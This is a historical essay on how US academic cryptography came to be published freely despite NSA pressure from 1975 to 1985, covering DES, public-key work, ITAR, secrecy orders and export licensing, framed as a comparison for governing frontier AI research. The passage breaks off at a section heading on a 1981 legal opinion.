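# Why academic cryptography escaped NSA control by the mid-1980s, and whether frontier AI research is in the same position

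## What the NSA lost and what it kept, 1975 to 1985

Public cryptography is work on making and breaking codes that people do outside government and publish or sell openly. Little of it existed in the United States before the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had the field nearly to itself. When university researchers began to publish in it, NSA officials looked for ways to restrict what they could print. By the mid-1980s the researchers were publishing freely, but the agency still had a large say in which encryption products could be exported. Participants and historians have given different reasons for this outcome. Those reasons bear on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the research behind them, because they may help show whether a government could keep that research from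 being published or would end up controlling only exports.

### What the agency does and why papers worried it

President Truman created the NSA in October 1952 with a Top Secret memorandum. No director of the agency appeared before a congressional committee in public until 1975. The agency's two jobs are signals intelligence, which means intercepting and reading other parties' communications, and communications security, which means protecting one's own, largely by encryption.

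NSA officials argued that published cryptography threatened both the agency's ability to read foreign communications and its ability to protect American ones. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), they feared that foreign governments would learn from the open literature that their ciphers were weak and switch to ones the NSA could not break. They also feared that an academic might independently publish a principle that US government machines relied on, and so help a foreign power attack American traffic.

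The long life of the equipment made this second danger worse. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that some encoding machines then in service dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on codes meant to last through 2030. But Wallerstein also warned that businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications, and that too much secrecy about encryption would leave them without a defence against foreign agents who might tamper with their data.

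### DES and public-key cryptography

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, which in a computer is a string of bits. The designers can publish the method as long as users keep their keys secret and there are too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, proposed such a cipher for unclassified government data and recommended it to businesses as well. IBM had developed the underlying technology. The bureau issued the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a 56-bit key.

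A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so key length was the main point of dispute. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on declassified NSA documents, reports that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and that the two sides settled on 56. Each 8-bit difference changes the work of trying every key by a factor of 256. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in July 1977, later described the aim as a cipher that would protect companies from competitors but not from a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

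DES, like all older ciphers, requires the sender and receiver to already hold the same secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which described a way to avoid this requirement, called public-key cryptography. Each user has a published key and a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner's secret key can decrypt it, so strangers can write to each other securely without first exchanging a secret.

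The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a working system, RSA. It relied on the fact that computers of the time could multiply two large prime numbers quickly but had no known practical way to recover them from the product. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. NSA officials accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material but still regarded the technique as classified.

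### Pressure on researchers, 1977 to 1981

The closest thing the NSA had to a legal means of control was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department rules that require a licence to export listed weapons and related technical data. The list included cryptographic devices. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, showed that "technical data" covered any unclassified information that someone could use, or adapt, to design or make a listed item, and that a person could "export" it by speech or by showing it to someone. On a literal reading, a professor who explained a new cipher to an audience that included foreigners might be exporting technical data. A wilful violation carried up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

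Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, presented that reading in a July 1977 letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The letter listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's papers, without naming Hellman, and warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer wrote as an IEEE member and gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* then discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found that he had acted alone.

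Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University in October 1977. Stanford's lawyer advised that publishing would not in itself break the law. Hellman recalled to Corrigan-Gibbs that the lawyer also said the university would defend them in court but could not go to jail for them. The lawyer thought Stanford would find it harder to justify paying a student's legal bills than a professor's. So on 10 October Hellman gave the students' papers while Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage. The government took no action.

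George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a cipher device, and a university foundation applied for a patent on it. On 21 April 1978, at the NSA's request, Davida received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. He could not disclose the patent application or discuss the device with anyone except federal agents, and faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he did. The order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Newspapers across the country reported the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order on 15 June. Inman blamed a mid-level official and said that the NSA would never have sought an order if Davida had just published in a journal.

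That remark was legally accurate, since the Act covers only people who apply for patents. Inman was just as frank in January 1979, when he gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said he knew of "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing nongovernmental cryptography inside the United States, and complained that the government had too little power over it. The agency's position was less settled than the speech suggests. Pierce writes that the NSA told a group of academics in 1980 that ITAR did authorise prior restraint, which requires official permission before publication. In any case, Inman wanted new authority, and NSA officials had by then considered both legislation and voluntary arrangements.

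The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up that group of academics, the Public Cryptography Study Group, in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its members considered a compulsory system and rejected it, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they recommended the voluntary arrangement, under which the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each paper promptly, with any request for changes or delay and as much explanation as it could give. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result or decline to take part. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could become the first step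 to a compulsory one.

### The outcome

By 1985 the United States had no general system of compulsory review for cryptography papers, and the government had prosecuted nobody for publishing one. But researchers could become subject to a form of compulsory review by accepting a grant. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science, required Adleman, as a condition of a grant, to submit any results that might need classification before publishing them and to wait up to 60 days for an answer. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

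Sources disagree about how seriously researchers took the voluntary scheme. Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019), citing a March 1982 congressional hearing, gives 25 papers submitted by 1982, while Wallerstein gives about 46 for the same year. Pierce repeats a contemporary judgement that the intended participants had all but ignored it. Wallerstein's figure suggests substantial participation in a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year, but it may include papers from MIT, which already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography results. On any count, the scheme had little effect on what was published. The NSA found national security problems in two of the 46 papers and settled both with the authors. Inman later recalled that the scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart", although the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes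 it as still in effect.

The agency kept a good deal:

- Export licensing. Encryption devices and software stayed under ITAR, and the NSA advised the State and Commerce Departments on which products could go abroad. The same rules still covered technical data, so the legal threat behind Meyer's letter remained on the books.
- Influence over standards. The NSA tested and certified DES products, more than 400 of them by 1986. A presidential directive of 1984 also gave its director the job of reviewing and approving security standards for government information systems. Congress moved responsibility for unclassified standards to the Commerce Department only in 1987.
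- Secrecy orders. The Invention Secrecy Act stood unchanged. The NSA did use it sparingly after the Davida affair: a board of senior staff had to agree to each request, and by 1980 only seven of its orders were in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.
- Some research money. The NSA commented on cryptography proposals sent to the NSF, and after a dispute between the two agencies over who should pay for the work, it began making unclassified grants of its own in fiscal year 1982.

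The word "escape" is therefore only partly right, because the NSA had never had legal control over academic cryptography. Before the 1970s it had a monopoly in practice, because almost nobody outside government did the work. It lost that monopoly and failed to get a law to replace it, but it kept its hold on products. An American engineer could publish a strong cipher in a journal but needed a licence to sell a machine containing it to a customer in France.

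Open publication also weakened the export controls. Foley points out that foreign companies could read the American papers and build their own versions of systems such as DES, so the export rules restricted American sellers more reliably than they restricted the spread of the technology. Even so, the NSA seems to have suffered less than it feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new ciphers spread much more slowly than expected and that less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. Inman, a former director, was speaking decades later about matters that outsiders cannot check, but he did at least admit that the agency had been too alarmed at first.

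### Five explanations and three tests

Five explanations for the outcome are in circulation, and they can overlap.

- Commercial and banking demand. Companies that moved money and records by computer needed encryption that the government was not going to supply, and this gave public research a purpose and powerful friends. Inman blamed the "explosion" of uses for the end of voluntary review.
- Legal doubt. In May 1978 the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows, concluded that ITAR was unconstitutional as a prior restraint on private cryptographic ideas. Officials may have held back because they expected to lose in court.
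- The spread of researchers abroad. If people in other countries could do the same work, silencing Americans would have cost the United States its lead without keeping the ideas from anyone.
- Hostile press coverage. Hellman remembered the newspapers as being entirely on the researchers' side once the argument was about the freedom to publish. Foley gives most of the credit to free speech and the public outcry together.
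- The NSA's preference for controlling exports. On this view the agency was not so much beaten as selective. It let the papers go because it could protect most of its interception work by controlling products, and fighting professors cost more than it was worth.

All five sound plausible, and a historian could find a quotation for each. Three tests help to tell them apart.

A condition can help explain why the NSA gave way only if it was in place beforehand. The agency retreated in steps, so the answer depends on the step. The Justice Department's opinion came seven months after the Cornell symposium, so it cannot explain why the government let the symposium go ahead. But it came before the Patent Office withdrew the Davida order, before the study group chose a voluntary system in 1981, and before the NSA accepted that system in April 1982.

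Another test is whether the decision-makers cited the condition as a reason. Internal documents from the time should count for more than speeches or interviews, because agency directors have an incentive to present a retreat as a choice, and researchers to remember it as a victory for principle.

The last test is to see whether controls on publishing held in fields where the condition was absent. If censorship lasted in a field with no commercial market, that supports the explanation based on commercial demand. If it lasted in a field where the press was just as hostile, press coverage cannot have been enough by itself. There are only a few such fields, and they differ from cryptography in many ways, so this test can weaken an explanation more easily than prove one.

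## What the NSA's own records say

Three internal documents, now partly public, indicate that the NSA wanted to control both publication and exports. Its officials looked for ways to restrict publication from 1977 onward, and in 1981 they were still worried about academic papers, even though they thought export controls largely took care of equipment. These officials were writing for readers with security clearances, so they had less reason than a director giving a speech to present a retreat as deliberate. If the agency had allowed the papers to be published because it preferred to control exports, the documents should show officials making that choice.

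### The documents and their gaps

*A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973) is the only one of the documents that dates from the period. It contains Boak's lectures to NSA trainees on protecting the government's own communications, and a second volume, from July 1981, has a chapter on public cryptography. Boak was also involved in the dispute. In April 1977 he and a colleague visited the National Science Foundation (NSF) to discuss its grants for cryptography, and the official in charge refused to give the NSA any control over them.

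The longest account is *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), a Top Secret history of the NSA written in several volumes for the agency's own history office. The volume on the 1970s has several pages on public cryptography. The volume on the 1980s carries a notice that the conclusions are Johnson's and not necessarily official.

Another record is "NSA Comes Out of the Closet", an article from the agency's classified journal. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), someone requested the article in November 2009 and the agency released it in April 2021, still withholding the author's name. The article appeared in spring 1996 and has a footnote dated July 1995, according to Patti's *Clarification* (2021), which corrected an early reader's guess of about 1983. The author therefore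 already knew the outcome when writing it.

The internal history cites the article for most of its material on public cryptography, including the options that officials put to Admiral Inman and the bill they drafted, so it is not an independent source. The historian also interviewed Inman, but not until June 1997, twenty years after the events.

The NSA also cut passages before it released these texts. In the internal history, a sentence about Hellman and Diffie breaks off after their names. Another passage describes a disagreement among NSA staff over whether to help the National Bureau of Standards with DES. The released version includes the argument for helping, that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading foreign ones. The opposing argument was apparently deleted.

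Such gaps can hide important motives as well as details. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. American officials who knew this would have had a strong reason to discourage foreign customers from scrutinizing their ciphers, but the released passages on public cryptography do not mention the arrangement. These records are better evidence of what officials believed and wanted than of why events turned out as they did.

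### Three options for a new director

The agency's historian writes that the NSA "hunted diligently" for a way to stop cryptography from going public. One idea was to apply ITAR to academic papers. Staff argued about whether the rules covered researchers who had no particular intention of exporting anything, since the law exempted published, publicly available information. Joseph Meyer, who was pushing the idea inside the agency, sent his warning letter to the IEEE in July 1977 without waiting for a decision.

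Inman later denied that the NSA had tried to suppress scholarly work. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), he cited the Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. He was right about the letter, but he left out that the agency had been considering the same step.

Meyer's letter went out at almost the same time as Inman took office. That autumn and winter the new director had two groups study public cryptography, one of them a committee of senior NSA officials. The committee gave him three alternatives:

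- Do nothing.
- Seek a law that would give the government additional controls.
- Seek voluntary cooperation from companies and universities.

The support for doing nothing came from G Group, the part of the NSA's signals intelligence operation that covered most countries outside the communist bloc. Its staff argued that any public discussion would make governments more aware of the weaknesses in their ciphers and could lead them to buy more secure machines. They thought the danger was greatest in the Third World. On this reasoning, a public fight over academic papers might do more damage than the papers themselves, because foreign ministries that never read mathematics journals might notice a dispute reported in the newspapers.

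G Group's position is the closest thing in these records to an official preference for leaving publication alone. But the released summary does not mention exports, and the argument that attention is dangerous does not depend on export controls. The other two options both involved restricting information inside the country. Nobody seems to have offered Inman a choice between controlling papers and controlling exports, presumably because the export rules for equipment were already in place and would stay whichever option he picked.

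Inman rejected the advice to do nothing and first chose to seek a law.

### The draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act

Daniel Silver, who headed the NSA's legal team, circulated a draft of a Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have created a U.S. Cryptologic Board that could restrict the dissemination of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Violators would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Under ITAR, the maximum prison term was two years and the fine was $100,000.

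This would have been a large change, because the Invention Secrecy Act applied only to people who sought patents, and ITAR covered papers only under an interpretation that was open to challenge. The board could have stopped a researcher from publishing in the United States even if the researcher had no patent application and no foreign audience. Five years was also a long time in a field where the main results of public-key cryptography had all appeared within about two years.

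The historian called the draft bill "basically dead on arrival" and found no evidence that anyone had seriously considered it. Inman himself doubted that Congress would act. The bill would have given the government new powers over cryptography at a time when both Congress and the White House wanted to free American commerce from restrictions imposed by the Pentagon. President Carter was then signing a directive that gave the Commerce Department part of the responsibility for protecting unclassified communications.

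The historian thus gives political and commercial reasons for the bill's failure, and does not suggest that NSA officials dropped it because export controls would be enough or because they had decided publication did not matter. The account does not mention a fear of losing in court either, but this omission is weaker evidence, since a short summary written twenty years later could easily have left out the lawyers.

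At about the same time, Inman had to decide whether to seek a secrecy order on a telephone scrambler that Carl Nicolai, a Seattle entrepreneur, had applied to patent. According to the 1996 article, which the same comment on Schneier on Security quotes at length, the agency reviewed the application in April 1978 and its directorates disagreed. Neither the research staff nor the communications security staff thought the device should be secret. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that it used well-known techniques and that it was too late to "close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The operations directorate, which handled signals intelligence, wanted a secrecy order. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and asked for one.

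Nicolai fought the order and the government withdrew it. Diffie and Landau (2007) report in *Privacy on the Line* that the ostensible reason was that the order had been a mistake. The episode concerned a device, not a paper, so it offers little direct evidence about publication. It does suggest how Inman weighed such cases in his first year. When the staff split, he sided with those who wanted more secrecy, even after his own specialists had told him that it would not achieve much.

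### Inman's 1979 speech and the turn to persuasion

The historian writes that Inman believed from the start that he would need to persuade academics, because a law alone would not be enough. That could be hindsight, but his early trips to universities support it. At Berkeley he spent an hour with hostile faculty members in what he called a "dialogue of the deaf". Then Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked the others how they would deal with the danger if Inman were telling the truth about it. The discussion turned to possible compromises, and the faculty asked for a go-between whom both sides could trust. Inman took the idea to Richard Atkinson, the head of the NSF. Atkinson suggested the American Council on Education and offered to pay for the work.

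In January 1979 Inman made the case in public, at the annual meeting of the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. He called the speech a significant break with the agency's traditions. He argued that the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information within the United States seriously endangered the national interest. He also came close to discussing the agency's most sensitive work when he said that the NSA would not still be in the signals intelligence business if it did not at least occasionally break a code.

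Inman then proposed a dialogue in which each side would try to understand what the other stood to lose. The government would let information circulate in most cases and act only in the most difficult ones, though it might sometimes have to restrict extremely sensitive technology. The speech also contained the threat that Diffie and Landau describe, that the NSA would seek laws to limit publication if universities and industry would not reach an agreement with it. Inman's own bill had made no progress, so the threat was probably weaker than his audience could have known.

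He complained about information circulating within the United States, and the gap he pointed to in the government's powers was in its control over domestic publication. This choice of subject matters for the export explanation because he could have told the audience that the NSA was content to let Americans publish what they liked and would only watch what left the country.

The council's study group met over the following two years and produced the voluntary scheme. Martin Hellman voted for it after Inman lobbied him privately. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the NSA had hoped the group would recommend legal restraints. The internal history emphasizes Inman's search for a compromise more. The two accounts are broadly consistent if he wanted a law, doubted he could get one and was willing to accept less.

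### What trainees were told in 1981

The chapter on public cryptography in the July 1981 lectures is the best evidence of the agency's priorities. The author wrote it after the study group had recommended the voluntary scheme but before the NSA had accepted it, without knowing how the decision would turn out.

The lecturer told trainees that American companies making and selling encryption equipment were "not our biggest problem", partly because the government already controlled such equipment, particularly its export, and partly because companies seldom wanted to publish the details of their research on breaking ciphers. The lecturer said the issue that "continues to fester" was academic freedom versus national security. NSA staff agreed that unrestrained academic work could harm the agency's mission. The agency feared that first-class American academics would teach foreign governments to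 protect themselves, and that one of these academics would publish a way to attack American systems. Staff thought the first was more likely.

A passage shortly before this chapter helps to explain why papers worried people who felt reasonably secure about machines. Staff deciding whether to release information were supposed to ask whether it would help any target of American signals intelligence improve its ciphers. The lecturer warned them not to think only of the Soviet Union, because information of little use to Soviet experts could be extremely valuable to other countries. G Group made a similar argument in 1977. An export licence could stop an American company from selling such a country a good cipher machine, but it could not stop a Swiss manufacturer that read American journals from doing so.

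The lecturer then reviewed the government's means of restraining academics and judged them "rather limited". Officials had made what the chapter calls half-hearted attempts to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons research, without much success. They had also noticed that the government paid for most serious unclassified research in the field, which ought to have given it some influence. But the grant administrators mostly came from universities and sympathised with the researchers. The lecturer concluded that the long-run outcome would probably depend more on the good will of influential academics than on laws, money or any other form of control. University administrators seemed more open to the agency's concerns than individual professors were.

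These means of influence over academics do not include ITAR. According to Pierce, the NSA had told the study group only a year earlier that ITAR authorised prior restraint on cryptographic papers. A classified lecture on the agency's leverage would have been a natural place to mention ITAR if staff had still believed they could use it against professors. The omission suggests that people inside the agency took the legal threat less seriously than they let outsiders think, but one chapter by one author is weak evidence.

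Some staff also saw benefits in public cryptography. Most military voice communications and nearly all civilian government ones still had no protection, and an opponent could listen to them for almost nothing. Cheap commercial equipment might be a net gain even if it was weaker than the NSA's own, though sales had so far been slow. The lecturer also had doubts about public-key cryptography. A sender could not decrypt his own message to check it, the workarounds were clumsy, and users would still have to guard their secret keys and change them fairly often. Someone who thought this way might have found the new papers less alarming than they had first seemed. The agency later changed its mind and used a form of public-key cryptography in its third-generation secure telephone, which it began to deliver in 1987.

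The lecturer worked in communications security, the side of the agency that had the most to gain from better American ciphers. Officers in signals intelligence may have been more worried about both equipment and papers. But even the more sympathetic communications security side described publication as the unsolved problem, which contradicts the idea that the NSA gave up on controlling papers because export controls were enough.

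### First choice or fallback

Diffie and Landau regard export control as a fallback. In their account, the government wanted the kind of legal control over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy, failed dramatically to get it, and soon realised that it could still control which products people used. Diffie was a party to the dispute and has no reason to favour the NSA, but the agency's records support the same order of events. The NSA looked for ways to restrict papers, drafted a bill, turned to persuasion, and ended up with a voluntary scheme and the export rules it already had.

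The word "fallback" can mislead, though, because the NSA had not neglected products in the meantime. When it agreed to help with DES in the early 1970s, some of its staff hoped that a single influential standard would drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency with fewer to worry about. The NSA was thus trying to manage the market before the first public-key paper appeared. After the President's directive, Commerce Department officials claimed authority over export policy for cryptography and over dealings with academics, and the NSA strongly opposed both claims. It would have had little reason to contest both if it had been ready to trade one kind of control for the other.

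The preference explanation also has difficulty accounting for the timing. Export controls on encryption equipment existed before 1977 and did not change during the dispute, so they cannot by themselves explain why the NSA sought a law in 1978 and accepted a voluntary scheme in 1982. Something else must have changed, or officials must have learned that they could not get a law.

A more modest version of the explanation is still plausible. Export rules covered equipment, so the agency could lose the argument over papers and still keep some control, which probably made it easier to stop fighting. *Clipper Chip*, an account of the later disputes over encryption, gives this some support. It reports that for most of the 1980s few people at the NSA worried much about public cryptography, because strong export laws kept anything as good as DES from leaving the country without restrictions. But this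 describes how officials felt after the retreat, and they may have come to be satisfied with an outcome they did not choose.

### How the agency used export licensing in the 1980s

A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad needed an individual licence from the State Department that named the product and the customer. The NSA was the department's most important adviser on cryptography. *It Came From Planet Clipper* goes further and says the NSA had primary responsibility for setting the policy, partly in consultation with COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls.

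The company could ask the State Department to transfer a product to the Commerce Department, which regulated goods with both civil and military uses. The answer mattered because, as Diffie and Landau explain, Commerce weighed the military risk of a sale against foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country. The munitions law had no such test, so officials could block a sale they judged unwise even if the customer would simply buy from a foreign supplier. The spread of cryptographic skill abroad was a good argument against censoring papers, but it carried no legal weight when an American company applied to export a machine under that law.

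Licensing also discouraged sales that the government might have approved. A decision could take weeks or months, longer than many businesses allowed for buying even a major system. Manufacturers often sold through dealers who did not know the final customer or would not identify them, so the rule about naming the customer made these sales very awkward. There was also no sensible technical line between military and civil products. Officials could tell a rifle from a howitzer by its calibre, but a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer was also good enough for a top-secret message.

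DES is the clearest case from the decade. Diffie and Landau write that the government first promised that DES products would be exportable, then broke the promise. Banks, which needed the same security in every country where they did business, negotiated special arrangements, while other sellers had to apply case by case. Allied governments had their own rules. The British control list of April 1976, partly reproduced in another reader's comment on Schneier on Security, covered cipher machines and their components but not simple devices that gave only some privacy. Such rules made weak products much easier to sell across borders than strong ones.

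Export controls eventually weakened encryption inside the United States as well. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and building a separate, stronger version of a product for the home market was expensive, so many sold the weaker version to everyone. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value export controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. If NSA officials had foreseen the domestic effect in 1981, they would have had a strong reason to prefer export controls. But Diffie and Landau write in their later book that, until the internet created a sudden commercial need for encryption, export control had by and large only its intended effect of restricting sales to foreign militaries. The domestic effect seems to belong mainly to the 1990s, and it would be a mistake to use it to explain the decisions of 1977 to 1982.

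The NSA also used means other than export licensing. In 1982 the National Bureau of Standards asked for proposals for a public-key standard and then, at the NSA's request, shelved the plan. In the mid-1980s the agency started a programme in which cleared companies would build products around secret NSA algorithms, sealed inside tamper-resistant chips. One class of these products, for sensitive but unclassified information, competed directly with DES. Diffie and Landau attribute the programme to the agency's distress at how widely available DES had become. If they are right, at least some senior officials had doubts about how much export licensing could contain, even if most of their colleagues did not. The programme failed commercially, and few of the products for unclassified information were built.

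Landau (2014) concludes in *Under the Radar* that the NSA worked against securing private communications from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, but also describes cases in which it helped. In the 1970s, for example, the agency warned IBM that Soviet agents were listening to executives' conversations on the company's microwave network.

The NSA's own account of licensing in these years is hard to find. The legible headings in Johnson's volume on the 1980s include computer security, terrorism and several spy cases, but none mentions public cryptography or export licences. This could mean that officials considered licensing routine, or that the history office left it out because it was too sensitive or too dull. Most of the evidence on how the NSA used its influence over exports therefore comes from people who opposed the policy.

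In a 1981 report for NTIA, the Commerce Department agency then competing with the NSA for authority, a contractor predicted that building powerful encryption into computer hardware would cost almost nothing within five to ten years. The forecast mattered because export licensing worked best when encryption came in separate, expensive machines with few buyers. As encryption became one feature among many in ordinary computers and software, each license refusal cost American companies more.

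In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company founded by RSA's inventors agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Trying every 40-bit key takes 1/65,536 of the work of trying every DES key. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could have found a 40-bit key in about a month. DES was by then the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. The NSA's historian acknowledged that people were using it widely abroad despite the export restrictions, and cited a March 1994 count of 1,952 products in 33 countries.

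## What government lawyers concluded

Justice Department lawyers wrote at length about the risk of losing in court, which the NSA's internal accounts of its failed bill do not mention. Between 1978 and 1984, the department's Office of Legal Counsel sent the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department four opinions on rules that required a licence to share technical data with foreigners. Each time, its lawyers concluded that the rules covered speech protected by the First Amendment. They did not conclude that the government had no power over cryptographic papers, which limits how much of the NSA's retreat the law can explain.

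Stanford's lawyer reviewed the arms export rules in 1977, before any of these opinions, and thought the researchers were within the law. Toby Berger, a Cornell professor, told Pierce in an April 1984 letter that Stanford might not have paid to defend a student, so Hellman's memory is not the only source for the story. The risk of prosecution still changed who spoke at the Cornell symposium, which shows that a rule can deter people who can't risk being the test case, even if it might not survive in court.

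### The 1978 opinion on cryptography

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether ITAR's restrictions on public cryptography were constitutional. John Harmon, who headed the office, replied on 11 May 1978. Harmon's successor, Theodore Olson, set out the reasoning in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981).

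Harmon first observed that the rules covered a company that sent blueprints abroad with an arms shipment but also, as written, almost anyone who took part in a discussion from which technical data could reach a foreigner. All of them needed to apply for a licence in advance unless a limited exemption covered them.

A requirement to apply for permission in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts treat much more harshly than a punishment imposed afterwards. Pierce traces the distinction to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who wrote that a free press meant freedom from "previous restraints" and that a publisher could still have to answer in court for what he printed. Under a licensing system, speaking without permission is an offence even if the speech does no harm, and an official decides what people may say before any judge has looked at it.

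The Supreme Court applied this distinction in 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court held that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and it refused to stop publication. The presumption is not absolute, since the Court had said in 1931 that a government could prevent a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. The Court never ruled directly on scientific papers, though it had listed serious scientific value among the qualities that give a work First Amendment protection.

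A licensing system can survive if it has the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out what they were:

- The censor must promptly either grant the licence or go to court to stop publication.
- The court must hear both sides, and the government must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the material.
- Any restraint before the court decides must be as short as possible and do no more than preserve the existing situation.

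ITAR had none of these safeguards. The State Department could refuse a licence without notice whenever it thought a refusal would advance world peace, national security or foreign policy. An applicant could ask the department to reconsider, but the department never had to get a judge's approval for its decision.

Harmon therefore concluded that ITAR's provisions were unconstitutional "insofar as they establish a prior restraint on disclosure of cryptographic ideas and information" that private scientists had developed. But according to Olson, Harmon thought the government might be able to keep licensing the same range of cryptographic information if it defined more precisely when officials could refuse a licence and took on the burden of getting prompt court review of every refusal.

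Later summaries give different weight to this qualification. In a 1984 footnote, Larry Simms, a deputy in the same office, leaves it out and reports only that the restriction amounted to an unconstitutional prior restraint. The summary accompanying the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* emphasizes the lack of meaningful safeguards, which is closer to Olson's account. On that reading, Harmon objected to how the government controlled cryptographic ideas and left open whether it could control them in another way.

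### Edler and help to foreign firms

The government won an important point in court that summer. Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, had agreed to give a French firm technical help and data on a tape-wrapping process with uses in missiles. Edler began the work while its export licence applications were pending and continued after the State Department refused them. The government prosecuted, and the trial court rejected Edler's argument that the information was protected speech and convicted the company.

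In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals court held that the government could require a licence for this kind of help, but it ordered a new trial because it thought the trial court had read the rules too broadly. The judges pointed out that the basic principles of the diesel engine are unclassified but could be used to make military trucks, which were on the munitions list. They worried that such a broad definition would interfere with scientific research and publishing, so they read two limits into it. The data had to be significantly and directly related to a specific item on the list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

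Olson explained why this reasoning covered help to a foreign firm but not general publication. The First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of conduct the government may regulate. Someone who agrees with another person to rob a bank and supplies the building plan, for example, cannot claim a right to free speech. Edler had a contract with the French firm, and the information was its contribution to their joint project. Someone who publishes a journal article has no such agreement with its readers, and so does not take part in whatever dangerous use one of them may make of it.

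Olson acknowledged that the comparison with a bank robbery is imperfect, because the French firm was not breaking any American law by making missile parts. He answered that the United States had a compelling interest in keeping sensitive technology from spreading, and that because it could not forbid foreigners to develop the technology, it could only control the Americans who helped them.

Pierce found the appeals court's distinction between speech and conduct unconvincing, arguing that all speech involves some conduct. The court had also rejected a complaint about ITAR's procedures, because an applicant could ask the State Department to reconsider and then sue. Pierce argued that this misread *Freedman*, which puts the burden of going to court on the government. If the court was right, however, one of Harmon's main objections was weaker than it seemed.

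The Justice Department stood by its advice. In August 1978 one of its lawyers, Larry Hammond, wrote to the White House science office that *Edler* was helpful for blueprints and similar data but did not settle the question of cryptographic ideas. He still thought the government needed to re-examine ITAR.

### The State Department's clarification of 1980

The State Department tried to address researchers' complaints without rewriting the rules. In February 1980 its Office of Munitions Control explained its interpretation of the rules in a newsletter. General mathematical information and basic theoretical research did not need a licence, but information did if its author intended it for direct use in cryptographic equipment or could reasonably expect such use. Such information included "algorithms and other procedures purporting to have advanced cryptologic application."

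The office also said that nobody needed approval to publish data within the United States, and that a footnote which seemed to make authors responsible for getting approval did not establish prepublication review. This gave journal authors most of what they wanted. But the newsletter also reminded readers that academic presentations and informal discussions needed prior approval if they disclosed cryptographic technical data to foreign nationals. A professor therefore needed approval to explain a new cipher to a French graduate student before publishing it, but not to publish it in a journal that foreigners could buy.

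The House Committee on Government Operations thought the newsletter clarified little. The exemption for basic theory was of doubtful use because, as George Davida told the committee, a programmer could turn a theoretical procedure into a working encryption device almost overnight. The office sent the newsletter to about 1,200 registered manufacturers and exporters and offered quick rulings to researchers who were unsure. By September 1980 it had issued no licences that year for exporting cryptographic technical data. Researchers may have had nothing to license, may not have known about the rule or may have been ignoring it.

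### Olson's opinion on the arms rules, July 1981

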